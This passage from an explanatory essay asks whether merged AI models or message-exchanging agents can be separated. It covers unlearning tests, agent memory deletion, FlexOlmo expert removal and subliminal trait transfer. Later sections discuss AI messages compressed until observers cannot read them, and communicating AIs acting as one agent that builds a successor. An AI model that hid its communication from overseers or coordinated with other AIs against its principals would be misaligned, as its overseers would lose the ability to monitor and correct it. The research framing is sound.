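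### Internal features

An image classifier may still respond distinctively to pictures from a removed class even if it never outputs that class's label. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) used five pictures from a removed class to locate it among the model's internal features, then measured how many of the class's pictures the model could recognize with this help.

After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, some methods scored close to 100% on this test, while a model retrained without the class scored 58.7%. Features learned from other classes can also describe an unfamiliar one, which fits the heavy overlap that Tang and colleagues found in the early layers of their network. Of the nine existing methods, six scored above the retrained model and three below it. The highest score, 99.98%, indicates a residue of about 41 points, because the residue is measured from the retrained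 model's score.

Results on one dataset poorly predicted results on another. With ten classes removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored 44.6%, and only three methods scored higher. One method scored 24% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. Ha and colleagues' method deliberately scatters the removed class's features, and its strongest version scored 0.2% on CIFAR-10. The scattering makes this kind of recovery very difficult, but it leaves the features far more scattered than those of a model that never saw the class.

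A low score rules out only this kind of grouping, and Ana's files might not form a single group. They cover many clients and subjects, whereas a class in these experiments contains pictures of one type of thing.

### Signs of particular training data

Ana may also want to make sure nobody can tell that her files were ever in the training data. Tests for this usually compare the probabilities the model gives the removed files with those it gives similar files it wasn't trained on. A model can fail to answer questions about a file and still give its exact wording an unusually high probability.

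The two groups of files need not look the same after a perfect removal. In DUSK, the removed document looks familiar even when tested on the retrained model, because 60 of the document's 72 professors also appear in the other documents. Jeung and colleagues therefore compared each method's result with the retrained model's. Most methods made the removed document look less familiar than it should. One method, NPO, left it too familiar, yet had already changed the model's response to the remaining documents.

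Hsu and colleagues looked for traces around the removed examples. They made many slightly altered copies of each removed picture and calculated

r = (share of copies the unlearned model recognizes) / (share the retrained model recognizes).

If the unlearned model recognizes 60 of 100 copies and the retrained model recognizes 40, the ratio r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests residue, even if both models get the original picture wrong. More than 7% of the removed CIFAR-10 pictures showed such residue when the alterations were too small for people to notice.

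Hsu and colleagues also proved that approximate removal can leave such disagreements near an example even when the removal meets a formal tolerance. The proof assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like real pictures. For exact removal, the probability in their formula is zero. A single value of r is hard to interpret because two models retrained with the same data left out can also disagree about altered pictures. Comparing several retrained models would show how much disagreement is normal.

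None of these tests can prove that Ana's files left no trace, since a better test might find one. The tests also require access to the files, so she or Ben would have to keep copies to check.

### Signs that a removal took place

Removing a contribution can itself leave evidence in the model's answers. Hu and colleagues point out that a stock answer such as "I don't know" would not match a retrained model's answer and might reveal something about the removed data. If Ben's model says "I don't know" only when someone asks about Ana's clients, a competitor could identify them by asking about a list of companies.

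In Singh and colleagues' test, only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to questions that were related to the facts targeted for removal, but that the model should still answer, were refusals or garbled text. This precision keeps the model useful, but it also makes a refusal a clearer sign that a fact was on the list for removal.

Very low scores can also reveal that something was removed. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) removed 1% of TOFU's authors from a small Llama model. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell to 0.038, while a model retrained without those authors scored 0.414, probably because it still produced plausible sentences that shared many words with the right answers. BLADE did very well by the usual rule that lower is better, but its result was a less convincing imitation of a model that had never read about these authors.

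Trouble with mixed questions is another possible sign. Hu and colleagues asked about Harry Potter and another fictional series in the same prompt. After reversed training, the model scored 0.14 on the other series, compared with 0.31 when they asked about it separately. They give no corresponding score for the original model, so part of the drop may come from asking two questions at once.

A model can show signs that something was removed even if none of the removed material is left. Ben could test for such signs by mixing his model's answers with those of several retrained models and asking someone to pick his out. If that person can't, someone with better questions still might.

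### Which findings apply to merged models

These experiments removed documents, facts or image classes from single models, and none removed one party's contribution from a merge of separately trained models. Their findings are most relevant when Ana and Ben cannot use exact subtraction, for example because they pooled their data or kept training the merged model.

The closest case is a test in which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used BLADE to remove private information that a chat model had learned through a low-rank adapter. The model had recalled 66.5% of the target content. BLADE reduced that recall by 81% and preserved 87% of the model's performance on the material it was supposed to keep. BLADE makes its changes in a new adapter that can be switched off to restore the original model, which makes mistakes easy to correct. However, Ana's contribution would still be in the underlying weights.

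If Ben can subtract Ana's task vector exactly, the weights contain no residue. No test can distinguish his model from the retrained reference, and the same further training would change both in the same way.

After an almost complete subtraction, the weights can still hold much more of a contribution than the model's answers show. In the three-weight network, subtracting 90% of Ana's task vector gives (0.86, 1.86, −0.49), which is close to Ben's own model, (0.8, 1.9, −0.5). The model's answers to questions about her clients might reveal nothing. But anyone with a copy of Ben's model could subtract it from these weights, leaving (0.06, −0.04, 0.01), and multiply by ten to get Ana's entire task vector. In a real model, this would also multiply any rounding errors by ten.

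### Copies, outputs and later models

Exact subtraction changes only the copy of the model that Ben applies it to. His backups and any copies that customers downloaded still contain Ana's contribution. So do the versions he trained further for particular customers, and exact subtraction no longer works on those. A smaller model trained to imitate the merged one may still reproduce her clients' vocabulary.

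The merged model's translations and reports also remain in Ben's files and his customers' inboxes, just as messages remain after agents with separate weights stop cooperating. If Ben later trains the model on these documents, some of Ana's contribution could return even after he had removed it exactly.

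## What it takes to undo coordination through messages

Suppose Ana and Ben never merge their models, which instead work together by exchanging text. When a shipment arrives with German papers, Ben's model sends them to Ana's, which returns a translation with notes, and Ben's model fills in the customs form. If Ana leaves, she still has her own weights, so the only task is to remove her model's influence from Ben's side. That influence can remain in four places.

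| Place | How Ben undoes it | How easily he can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | End it, or replay it without her messages | He can read the text, but not how it shaped later replies |
| Stored memory | Delete her messages and everything derived from them | He can read each entry, but needs records to tell where it came from |
| Written plans and instructions | Restore an earlier version | Very easily, by comparing versions |
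| Weights, if he trained on her messages | Restore a snapshot from before the training | Hardly at all, except by testing the model |

Messages from Ben's model can influence Ana's in the same ways. The target for removal is still what Ben would have had without Ana.

### The current conversation

Reading a message does not change a language model's weights. The message influences later replies because the conversation so far is part of the model's input. If nobody has saved anything from the conversation, Ben can remove that influence by closing it and starting a new one.

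Ana's model may have influenced Ben's without trying to. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures how a model's stated beliefs and actions change as text accumulates in its context, whether through ordinary reading and research or through deliberate persuasion by another agent.

Ben may not want to throw away weeks of work to get rid of one message. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied how to remove a single item from a running agent, so that it behaves as if it had never seen the item. Besides the messages, such an agent holds the summaries and plans it has written and a cache of calculations for text it has already read. Anything it produced after reading the item may depend on that item.

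The team compared several methods using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The middle column below gives the range over three sets of tasks. The last column covers a test in which a user told the agent to avoid one of two similar providers and then withdrew the instruction.

| Method | Item leaks during a task | Agent still avoids the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100% | 100% |
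| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Delete the source, keep summaries and plans | 39–94% | 80% |
| Replay without the item | 0% | 32% |
| Start again without the item | 0% | 32% |

The baseline is 32%, the rate at which an agent that never received the instruction chose the other provider. Deleting the memory record had no effect because the item was still in the running session. Telling the agent to forget the item mostly stopped it from mentioning it, but when asked what it had been told to forget, the agent revealed the item in at least 87% of cases.

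Replay works as follows:

1. Find the step at which the item first appeared.
2. Restore the agent's state from just before that step.
3. Feed in everything that came later, without the item, and let the agent write its summaries and plans again.

If the item appeared at step τ of a session with T steps, replay takes T − τ + 1 steps, or 20 steps for a message at step 81 of 100. Yao and colleagues proved that no exact method limited to reading saved states and running the agent forward can guarantee fewer. With matching random seeds, replay gave the same output as a full restart in all 450 trials. When only the item was cut from the cache, it still leaked in up to 93% of cases, because the agent had calculated the surrounding entries while reading it.

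The guarantee assumes that everything else the agent received would have been the same. That is reasonable for a document or a database lookup, but Ben's staff would have asked different questions if Ana's model had given them no answers. Replay also cannot reverse the agent's external actions, such as sending an email or booking a shipment. If Ana's first message came on the first day of the partnership, replaying from there is nearly a full restart.

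### Stored memory

Many agents save messages, or summaries of them, for later conversations. Ohrimenko (2026) shows in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that deleting information from commercial assistants can be hard. In one example, Copilot referred to a fact after the user had removed it from saved memories, because it was still in the chat history. Gemini let users delete individual prompts, but its replies to later prompts could still reveal what the deleted ones said.

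Information can also outlast the message that contained it when the model receives only recent text. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model received only the last five messages. The user's first message gave their location, the fourth drew on the first, and the eighth drew on the fourth. The eighth message still reflected the location, although the model no longer received the first message by then.

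Ohrimenko's solution is a provenance graph, which records the messages that were in the model's context when it wrote each reply. When a message is deleted, the system also deletes every reply that depended on it, directly or indirectly. If the previous exchange is always in context, each message is linked to all later ones, so deleting one deletes everything after it. To limit this, Ohrimenko's system gives the model only the most relevant stored messages, at most five. Ben would have to accept this restriction before he knew whether Ana would ever leave.

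In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a record. They gave an agent an invented secret, let the system save a summary, and deleted the original message. A second, matching agent never received the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in 68% of cases on one set of tests and 64% on another, and never from the second. The summaries were word-for-word copies, which made recovery easy. But three models still reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases when all that remained was its three parts, in separate records, and a rule for combining them.

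Recovery of the secret fell to zero when the system deleted or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included it. The benchmark had a complete record of sources, but a real system's records might have gaps. Blocking the agent from writing the secret back into memory was not enough, because it left the existing summaries in place.

Some systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems and found that none enforced the mark by default. The withdrawn facts still appeared in searches, ranked above their replacements, and agents acted on them.

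Ana and Ben both know about the customs form, so deleting everything connected with Ana could also delete what Ben's own files support. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) handles such cases by counting how many sources support each shared entry. Deleting one of Ana's messages lowers the count by one, and the entry is removed only when the count reaches zero. The form would therefore stay in memory, but the count alone would not remove a detail in the entry that only Ana had supplied.

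Ben's agent may also find the information again elsewhere. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) argues that removal has to cover the weights, the memory and the tools together, because an agent can use one of them to recover information removed from another. If Ben clears the memory but leaves Ana's translations in a mailbox that his agent can search, the agent can still recover them.

Less work covers memory shared by agents with different owners. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a working service that records where each memory came from and how it moves between agents. That would help Ben find Ana's entries, but someone still has to decide who may order a deletion and who checks that it reached every agent. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) raises both questions and finds that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back. Another survey,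 *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), notes that messages can carry information across ownership boundaries. If Ben's agent has passed Ana's notes to a customer's agent, Ben can ask for them to be deleted but can't delete them himself.

### Written plans and instructions

An agent often has a file that tells it how to behave. Suppose Ana's model persuaded Ben's to add "answer quickly and leave out minor doubts" to its file. Ben can find the line by comparing two versions of the file and delete it. But the agent may have been saving memories under that instruction for months, and deleting the line doesn't change them.

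Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this kind of situation. The paper divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Each layer gets a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r)/(o + 0.05).

Here, μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the agent's behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can see it. All four run from 0 to 1. The table shows three of the layers.

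| Layer | Visibility (o) | Reversibility (r) | Score (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed during use | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and did not measure them. The reversibility of 0.10 for weights seems too low for anyone who keeps snapshots, since restoring a snapshot reverses the change completely.

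In the experiment, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini began with a description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description that included instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent then received messages from a user who preferred quick, confident answers, and chose which of these exchanges to save. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as a suspicious payment, on scales from 1 to 7.

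| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

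About two-thirds of the shift remained even though the file was back to its original wording. The fraction depends on the scale, and for thoroughness it is 0.94.

This is one small experiment, with five tasks, one family of models and a model as judge. It also didn't test whether the agent would have become just as decisive if it had saved the user's messages under its original description. It might have, since the messages asked for speed and one asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. The result does show that restoring the file is not enough while the memories remain. If Tallam had deleted the memories too, the agent would have had the same weights and the same text as at the start, so its behaviour should have returned to the baseline.

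### Weights trained on another model's messages

If Ben fine-tunes his model on the translations it has received, the model would learn Ana's vocabulary and possibly facts about her clients. He could filter out anything that mentions the clients, but research on subliminal learning suggests that a filter may not catch everything.

Subliminal learning happens when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment, which they repeated with 10,000 examples per dataset:

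1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says "cat" far more often than before, although it has seen only numbers. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal responses, and the student learns to add a similar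 list. The same list may have a different effect in a model with a different base.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained the students with low-rank adapters of different sizes and found that the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a conversation. One student, trained to prefer wolves under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 13.0% without a prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Ben could easily miss a trait like this if he tested his model under the wrong prompt.

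Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million weights, so it does not occur only with adapters. They also found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They trained many students with different settings and compared each one's preference for the teacher's animal with that of control students. The next table shows how many students exceeded every control and how much the preference typically rose in those students.

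| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Architecture and training data, but neither starting weights nor order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore depends heavily on sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. Ana and Ben could reduce the risk by starting from different base models, which they can do if they exchange messages but not if they want to average their weights. This would not stop facts and vocabulary from passing openly through the messages.

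Transferred traits are becoming easier to find. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies them from the changes in a student's adapter, without access to the training data. *Trait-Direction Drift* suppresses the transfer during training by limiting how far the student can move in a monitored direction, but this requires knowing which direction to monitor. All these experiments concern simple traits such as a favourite animal, and nobody knows how much of a translation agency's way of working could pass through unrelated text.

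If Ben kept a snapshot from before he trained on Ana's messages, he can restore it and redo any other training without them. If he didn't, he has to use approximate removal methods, as he would after pooled training. He should also check any models he has trained on his own model's outputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked traits through chains of models, each trained on the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain.

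### Averaging outputs

Ana and Ben could cooperate more closely than by exchanging messages and still keep their weights separate. For example, they could run both models on the same text and average their probabilities for each next word. If Ana's model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and Ben's gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.7. When Ana leaves, Ben stops running her model and the probability goes back to 0.5. SISA relies on the same kind of separation. But if the two models have been writing a document together, the text so far still reflects Ana's model, and Ben's model will continue from it.

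Averaging models' outputs requires storing every model, as Kuo and colleagues note, but it can work better than averaging their weights. *FlexOlmo* compared the two using four models, one trained on public text and three trained further on maths, code or educational material. Across eight groups of benchmarks, a plain average of the weights scored 39.6. Averaging the outputs, with more influence given to the models that best predict the input, scored 43.4. Averaging the weights with a similar adjustment for each input scored 42.2, so much of the advantage came from adapting to the input.

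### Modules that a party can withdraw

FlexOlmo's own design is closer to a merged model, because the owners' modules, called experts, sit inside a network whose other parts are shared. A small component called the router chooses which experts to use for each piece of text. To make this work without pooling anyone's data, each owner trains their expert alongside a frozen public one:

1. Copy the public model's expert and train only the copy, together with its entry in the router, on the owner's data.
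2. Leave the public expert and all the shared parts unchanged, so that every owner's expert learns to work with the same partner.
3. Put the finished experts side by side and combine their router entries.

If Ana leaves, Ben deletes her expert and her entry in the router. No other expert was trained on her data or alongside her module, so the result is the model the other owners would have built without her. The FlexOlmo team tested this by removing the expert trained on news. The model became worse at writing news, and its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

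After combining the experts, the team can optionally train all the router entries together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. This raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8, but it weakens the guarantee because the other entries adjust to Ana's expert. To remove her influence, Ben would have to go back to the untuned entries and repeat the step without her.

Deleting a module also removes only what is inside it. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines existing specialist models in a similar way, but averages the parts that lie outside the experts. Removing Ana's expert would still leave her share in that average. The paper therefore recommends keeping the full average only when perfect unlearning isn't necessary. Otherwise, Ben should use an average that leaves her out.

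While Ana's expert is in use, it can reveal some of the data it was trained on. The FlexOlmo paper tested whether the model could complete 10,000 maths documents from their openings, almost word for word, in at least one of ten attempts. With the maths expert included, the model did so for 0.7% of the documents. A public model that had never seen the maths data did so for 0.1%, because some openings have predictable continuations. If a customer extracts one of Ana's documents in this way, they will still have it after her expert is removed.

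### Information that nobody can take back

Ana cannot take back information once Ben or his customers have it, whether the arrangement uses separate models, averaged outputs, removable modules or merged weights. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a paper on how inventors can show buyers their ideas without giving them away, states that "disclosed knowledge cannot typically be undisclosed." Even if Ben deletes every file and restores every snapshot, his staff will still remember what they read.

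An AI agent can be a partial exception if the parties prepare in advance. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) consider agents that commit to forgetting. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to look inside. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program is running there. Ana could let Ben's agent inspect her glossary inside such an environment, under a program that deletes the glossary if Ben decides not to buy it.

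This works only if the agent makes the commitment before it sees the glossary and the glossary never leaves the sealed environment. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted information from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use. Ben would also still know whether his agent judged the glossary worth buying.

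## Is merging weights inherently harder to reverse than exchanging messages?

It is natural to think so. Averaging two models seems like mixing two colours of paint, while models that exchange messages stay in separate files. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A merge puts every party's contribution into the same numbers, and an exchange of messages does not.
2. Nobody can work out the separate contributions from the merged numbers alone.
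3. The records that would allow subtraction are missing, or later training has made them useless.
4. Models that only exchange messages keep separate states, which their owners can pull apart at any time.

The conclusion that merging weights is inherently harder to reverse than exchanging messages is a claim about merging itself. It is too strong if merges are hard to undo only because people lose files or keep training.

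### Sharing the same numbers

An ordinary merge combines all contributions in the same numbers, but that alone does not prevent separating them. If Ana pays €300 into a joint account and Ben pays €500, no particular euro of the €800 balance belongs to either of them, but the bank statement still shows exactly how much to pay back to each. Similarly, if the task vectors from a linear merge are saved, they can be used to work out how much to subtract from each weight to remove one contribution.

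Subtracting a party's contribution only has to restore the right weights, so it can work even though skills, unlike money in a bank account, don't simply add up. The bank account comparison fails for TIES, whose sign vote can discard one party's change to a weight because of the other party's change.

Messages can also end up mixed into weights. If Ben fine-tunes his model on Ana's translations, what the model learns from them goes into the same weights as what it learned from his freight documents.

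### Working out the parts from the total

The second premise is correct, because each weight in a merged model gives one equation with at least two unknowns. But "alone" excludes all records, so a fair comparison has to exclude them for messages too. Suppose Ben's agent has a plan that allows four days for customs clearance. Ana's model may have asked for two of those days, or one, or none. Without a log, her model's contribution can't be recovered from the four-day figure any more than it could be from a merged weight.

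Text usually contains more clues about its source than weights do, though. A note about German contract law in a freight company's files probably came from Ana, while a change of 0.003 in a weight could have come from anyone. Even without records, Ben can often make a good guess about who contributed a piece of text, although he may wrongly delete something that his own files also contained.

### Missing records and later training

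Whether records are missing depends on whether people keep them. Merging two models leaves the originals intact, because the program reads two files and writes a third. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, Ana's task vector takes up about 14 GB in the same format. A thousand 2 kB messages a day add up to about 0.7 GB a year. The messages take less space, but Ben has to record the source and later use of all 365,000, while he needs to save the task vector only once.

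Simply subtracting one principal's contribution becomes inexact once the merged model is trained further, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Training causes this effect, which also occurs when separate models train on each other's messages.

A defender of the argument could reply that merging leads to joint training. People want one shared model so they can keep using and improving it, and Im and colleagues found that repeated merging usually works better than merging once. This is a good reason to expect many real merges to be hard to undo, but the difficulty is avoidable, since Ana and Ben could continue training separate copies and merge them again from the original base.

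### Separate models that learn from each other

Models that exchange messages keep separate weights until someone trains on the messages, but their memories and instructions can change much sooner. In Tallam's small experiment, restoring an agent's original instructions left 68% of a change in its style in place, because the agent had kept its memories.

Once training starts, the weights can converge too. In the one-weight network, Ana's files pull the weight towards 4 and Ben's pull it towards 2. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a copy that starts at 0. In every round, each copy first trains on its owner's files, which moves it halfway to its target. It then trains on the other copy's messages, which moves it part of the way towards that copy. The table shows Ben's weight.

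| How far each copy moves towards the other | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.25 | 1.94 | 2.66 |
| Half of the way | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |

The bottom row is exactly what Ana and Ben would get by averaging their weights after every round, because two numbers that each move halfway towards the other meet at their average. With weaker learning, the copies stay different, but Ben's is 0.66 higher after ten rounds than it would have been without Ana.

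He cannot subtract that difference using his records. The updates he made in response to Ana's messages total 3.22, and subtracting them from 2.66 gives −0.56 instead of 2. Each time her messages raised his weight, updates from his own files lowered it again, and the subtraction leaves those corrections in the model.

The example exaggerates the effect because messages between real models do not reveal their weights. But subliminal learning shows that this kind of pull can exist between models with the same base.

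### Four cases

How hard it is to separate Ana and Ben depends on what they did during the partnership.

| Arrangement | How Ben removes Ana's contribution | What Ana leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| One recorded linear merge, with no later training | Subtract her task vector | Her saved model from before the merge |
| A merge followed by a year of training | Return to his model from before the merge and retrain, or use an approximate method | Her saved model, now a year old |
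| Messages that nobody stores | End the conversation | Her current model, unchanged |
| A year of messages that both models learn from | Return to his model from before it learned from her messages and retrain, or use an approximate method | Her current model, which now contains some of Ben's contribution |

Merging weights is not always harder to reverse than exchanging messages, and it can be much easier. If the merge was recorded, undoing it takes one subtraction per weight. If two models instead learn from each other's messages for a year, both have to be repaired, and neither owner can do that by subtracting a list of numbers.

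The comparison is also uneven because it sets a well-documented merge against messages that are hardest to separate out. If nobody trains afterwards, unstored messages are slightly easier to undo than a recorded merge, because ending a conversation requires no files.

If Ben trains for a year under either arrangement, the amount of training he has to redo to remove Ana's contribution depends on when he started learning from her. Suppose he trains his model every month and first uses her messages in month nine. His snapshot from the end of month eight contains nothing learned from her, so he has to redo only four months of training. If he had instead merged with her at the start of the year and trained the merged model, every later snapshot would contain her contribution, and he would have to redo all twelve months. He would also have to redo all twelve if he had trained on her messages from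 the beginning.

Researchers have mostly studied merging and messaging separately, so this comparison is based on how the procedures work. A direct test would give the same models the same files for the same length of time under both arrangements. It would then compare each remaining model with its retrained reference.

### What is left of "inherently"

Merging weights and exchanging messages still differ when both have equally good records, the same amount of later learning and the same duration. Merging always changes the shared model's weights, while exchanging messages changes weights only if someone decides to train on the messages, so messages are safer for careless partners. Exchanging messages also lets Ana keep her own working model throughout, whereas after a merge she has one only if somebody saved it.

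Messages make it easier to withdraw part of a contribution. If one of Ana's clients objects, Ben can replay his agent's session without the messages about that client. Ana's task vector combines what her model learned from all her clients. To remove one client's influence exactly, she would have to retrain her model without that client's files, subtract her old task vector from the merge and add the new one.

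A recorded merge is easier to reverse than an exchange of messages when the whole contribution must be removed, because all of it entered at one known moment. Messages arrive thousands of times, and an agent may combine each one with earlier ones in its summaries and plans.

The difference matters more as the number of parties grows. The cost of coordinating human staff rises faster than their number, which limits the size of companies, and Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that artificial general intelligence could change this. If ten parties cooperate by all exchanging messages with one another, there are 45 pairs. When Ana leaves, the other nine have to remove her contributions from their own memories and find anything of hers that they passed on to one another. If the ten had made one recorded linear merge instead, a single subtraction would be enough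 for each copy of the merged model, however many parties there were.

### How visible each kind of change is

Ben can understand a message by reading it, but he cannot read a skill or a secret off a list of weights. That difference may not make messages much easier to undo, because finding a change is a different task from understanding it.

Ben can compare two files of weights and find exactly how much each number changed, but not what the changes do. Those numbers are all he needs to subtract a whole task vector. A log of messages shows him what each message said, but not which later replies it influenced, so to remove a message he has to trace its influence or replay everything that came after it. The weight change can therefore be easier to reverse, even though he can't read it. Readability helps most when he wants to remove only part of a contribution, or when he has no exact method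 and has to check how well an approximate one worked.

Messages between AIs may also become hard to read. In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about groups of AIs that together have general intelligence, Donald Hobson considered the effects of limiting how much the members could send one another. A limit might help an observer, because if the AIs had one very important bit of information and gigabytes of slightly useful information, a one-bit limit would show which bit mattered most. But it would also give the AIs a reason to compress their messages, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them.

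Ben would learn little more from a complete log of such messages than from a list of weights. He and Ana could require their models to write in plain language, but the messages would be longer.

### Restoring an old copy

If Ana kept a snapshot of her model from before the merge, she can undo the merge by restoring it, but the restored model will lack anything it would have learned since. Suppose her model could define 4,000 specialist terms when she merged it, and the merged model has since learned another 1,500 from her new client files. The snapshot can still define only the original 4,000. If she kept the new files, she can train the snapshot on them and get roughly the model she would have had alone.

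Restoring Ana's snapshot does not change Ben's model, which still contains all 5,500 terms. To remove them, he needs his own snapshot from before the merge and must retrain it on his files from the past year, leaving out any documents the merged model wrote. He and Ana must also decide what to do with files they produced together, such as bilingual contracts for a shared customer.

If the two principals have both snapshots and have sorted their files carefully, they can separate even after a year of joint training. Separating takes roughly the training each would have done alone, plus the work of sorting the files. If either snapshot is missing, one of them has to rely on an approximate method.

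### Whether two communicating AIs are already one agent

All of this assumes that merging differs from exchanging messages, which a participant in an online forum debate about merging AIs rejected. The participant argued that for any two AIs that would choose some strategy together, there could be a single AI that would choose the same strategy. Two AIs that can communicate are then indistinguishable from one AI with a different goal, and it makes no sense to count them. On this view, Ana's and Ben's models became one agent as soon as they could talk to each other.

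Two systems can behave identically while both parties take part and still differ in how easily one party's contribution can be removed. Suppose one translation service averages the outputs of Ana's and Ben's models, while another runs a single model that gives the same probabilities. If Ana leaves, the first service can switch off her model, but the second has no separate model of hers to remove.

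A group of AIs may not behave like a single agent. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo argues that a group is likely to be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence, because its members may have conflicting goals. He also allows for the opposite, since competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour.

The challenge is more convincing when the models learn from the messages they exchange. If each model trains on everything the other produces, they may come to share so much that keeping their weights in separate files makes little difference, as in the bottom row of the one-weight table.

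It also matters for successors, the new AIs that other AIs build to pursue a joint goal. The forum participant expected a pair of AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other staples, to act together like a single AI with an awkward combined goal, which would choose to build a successor with a more coherent goal or to change itself into one. If this is right, cooperation by messages may be only a stage on the way to a merger. The principals should then agree on exit terms at the start of the messaging, because their AIs may already be acting as a single AI by the time anyone proposes a successor.

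### Whether an AI's goals can be separated from the rest of it

The other challenge comes from a comment on Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The post suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions. The commenter objected that an AI might have no explicit utility function. Even if it behaved as though it were maximizing one, the function might be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down.

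Dai replied that the AIs would not have to write it down. They would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and could then build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of what those parts output. For an outcome x, the successor's goal would be

U(x) = w·U_Ana(x) + (1 − w)·U_Ben(x),

where w is the priority of Ana's goal. If her part gives an outcome 8 and Ben's gives it 4, then with w = ½ the successor scores it 6. Removing Ana's goal means setting w to zero, after which the score is 4. In this respect, leaving would be as easy as withdrawing a module.

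The rest of the successor would be harder to separate. If it had learned its skills and made its plans while pursuing the joint goal, deleting one term would not change what it had already learned. If nobody could isolate the goals from everything else, there would be no term to delete. The founders would have to combine their goals some other way, such as by averaging weights or further training, and leaving would depend on the same records as it would after any other merge.

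Dai considered this possibility too, but doubted that such AIs would prevail, because some AIs with separable goals would probably be nearly as intelligent and would win by merging and coordinating better. But that competition rewards AIs for being able to join a merger, which doesn't mean they can leave one.

Partners might prefer a successor whose goals nobody can separate. Ana would take a great risk by merging if Ben could delete her term after she had handed over her assets. Easy removal protects her only if she decides when it happens and gets her assets back.

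Even returning the assets may not restore what the founders had. In Dai's paperclip and staple example, each AI needs at least 60% of the universe, so an even split leaves both with a score of zero. Before the merger, each had some chance of reaching its goal.

The founders' original priorities may also be out of date by the time one of them leaves. Suppose they have different beliefs about the future and choose the plan that maximizes

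w·E_Ana[U_Ana] + (1 − w)·E_Ben[U_Ben],

where each expected value uses that founder's own beliefs. Once some event has happened, only the part of each expectation that involves the event still matters. The priority of each goal is therefore multiplied by the probability its founder had given to the event. If both began with a priority of ½, and Ana had thought the event 80% likely while Ben had thought it 20% likely, their priorities are now in the ratio 0.4 to 0.1, or 80% to 20%. If Ana then leaves, an agreement to divide the assets "by priority" could mean half for her or four-fifths.

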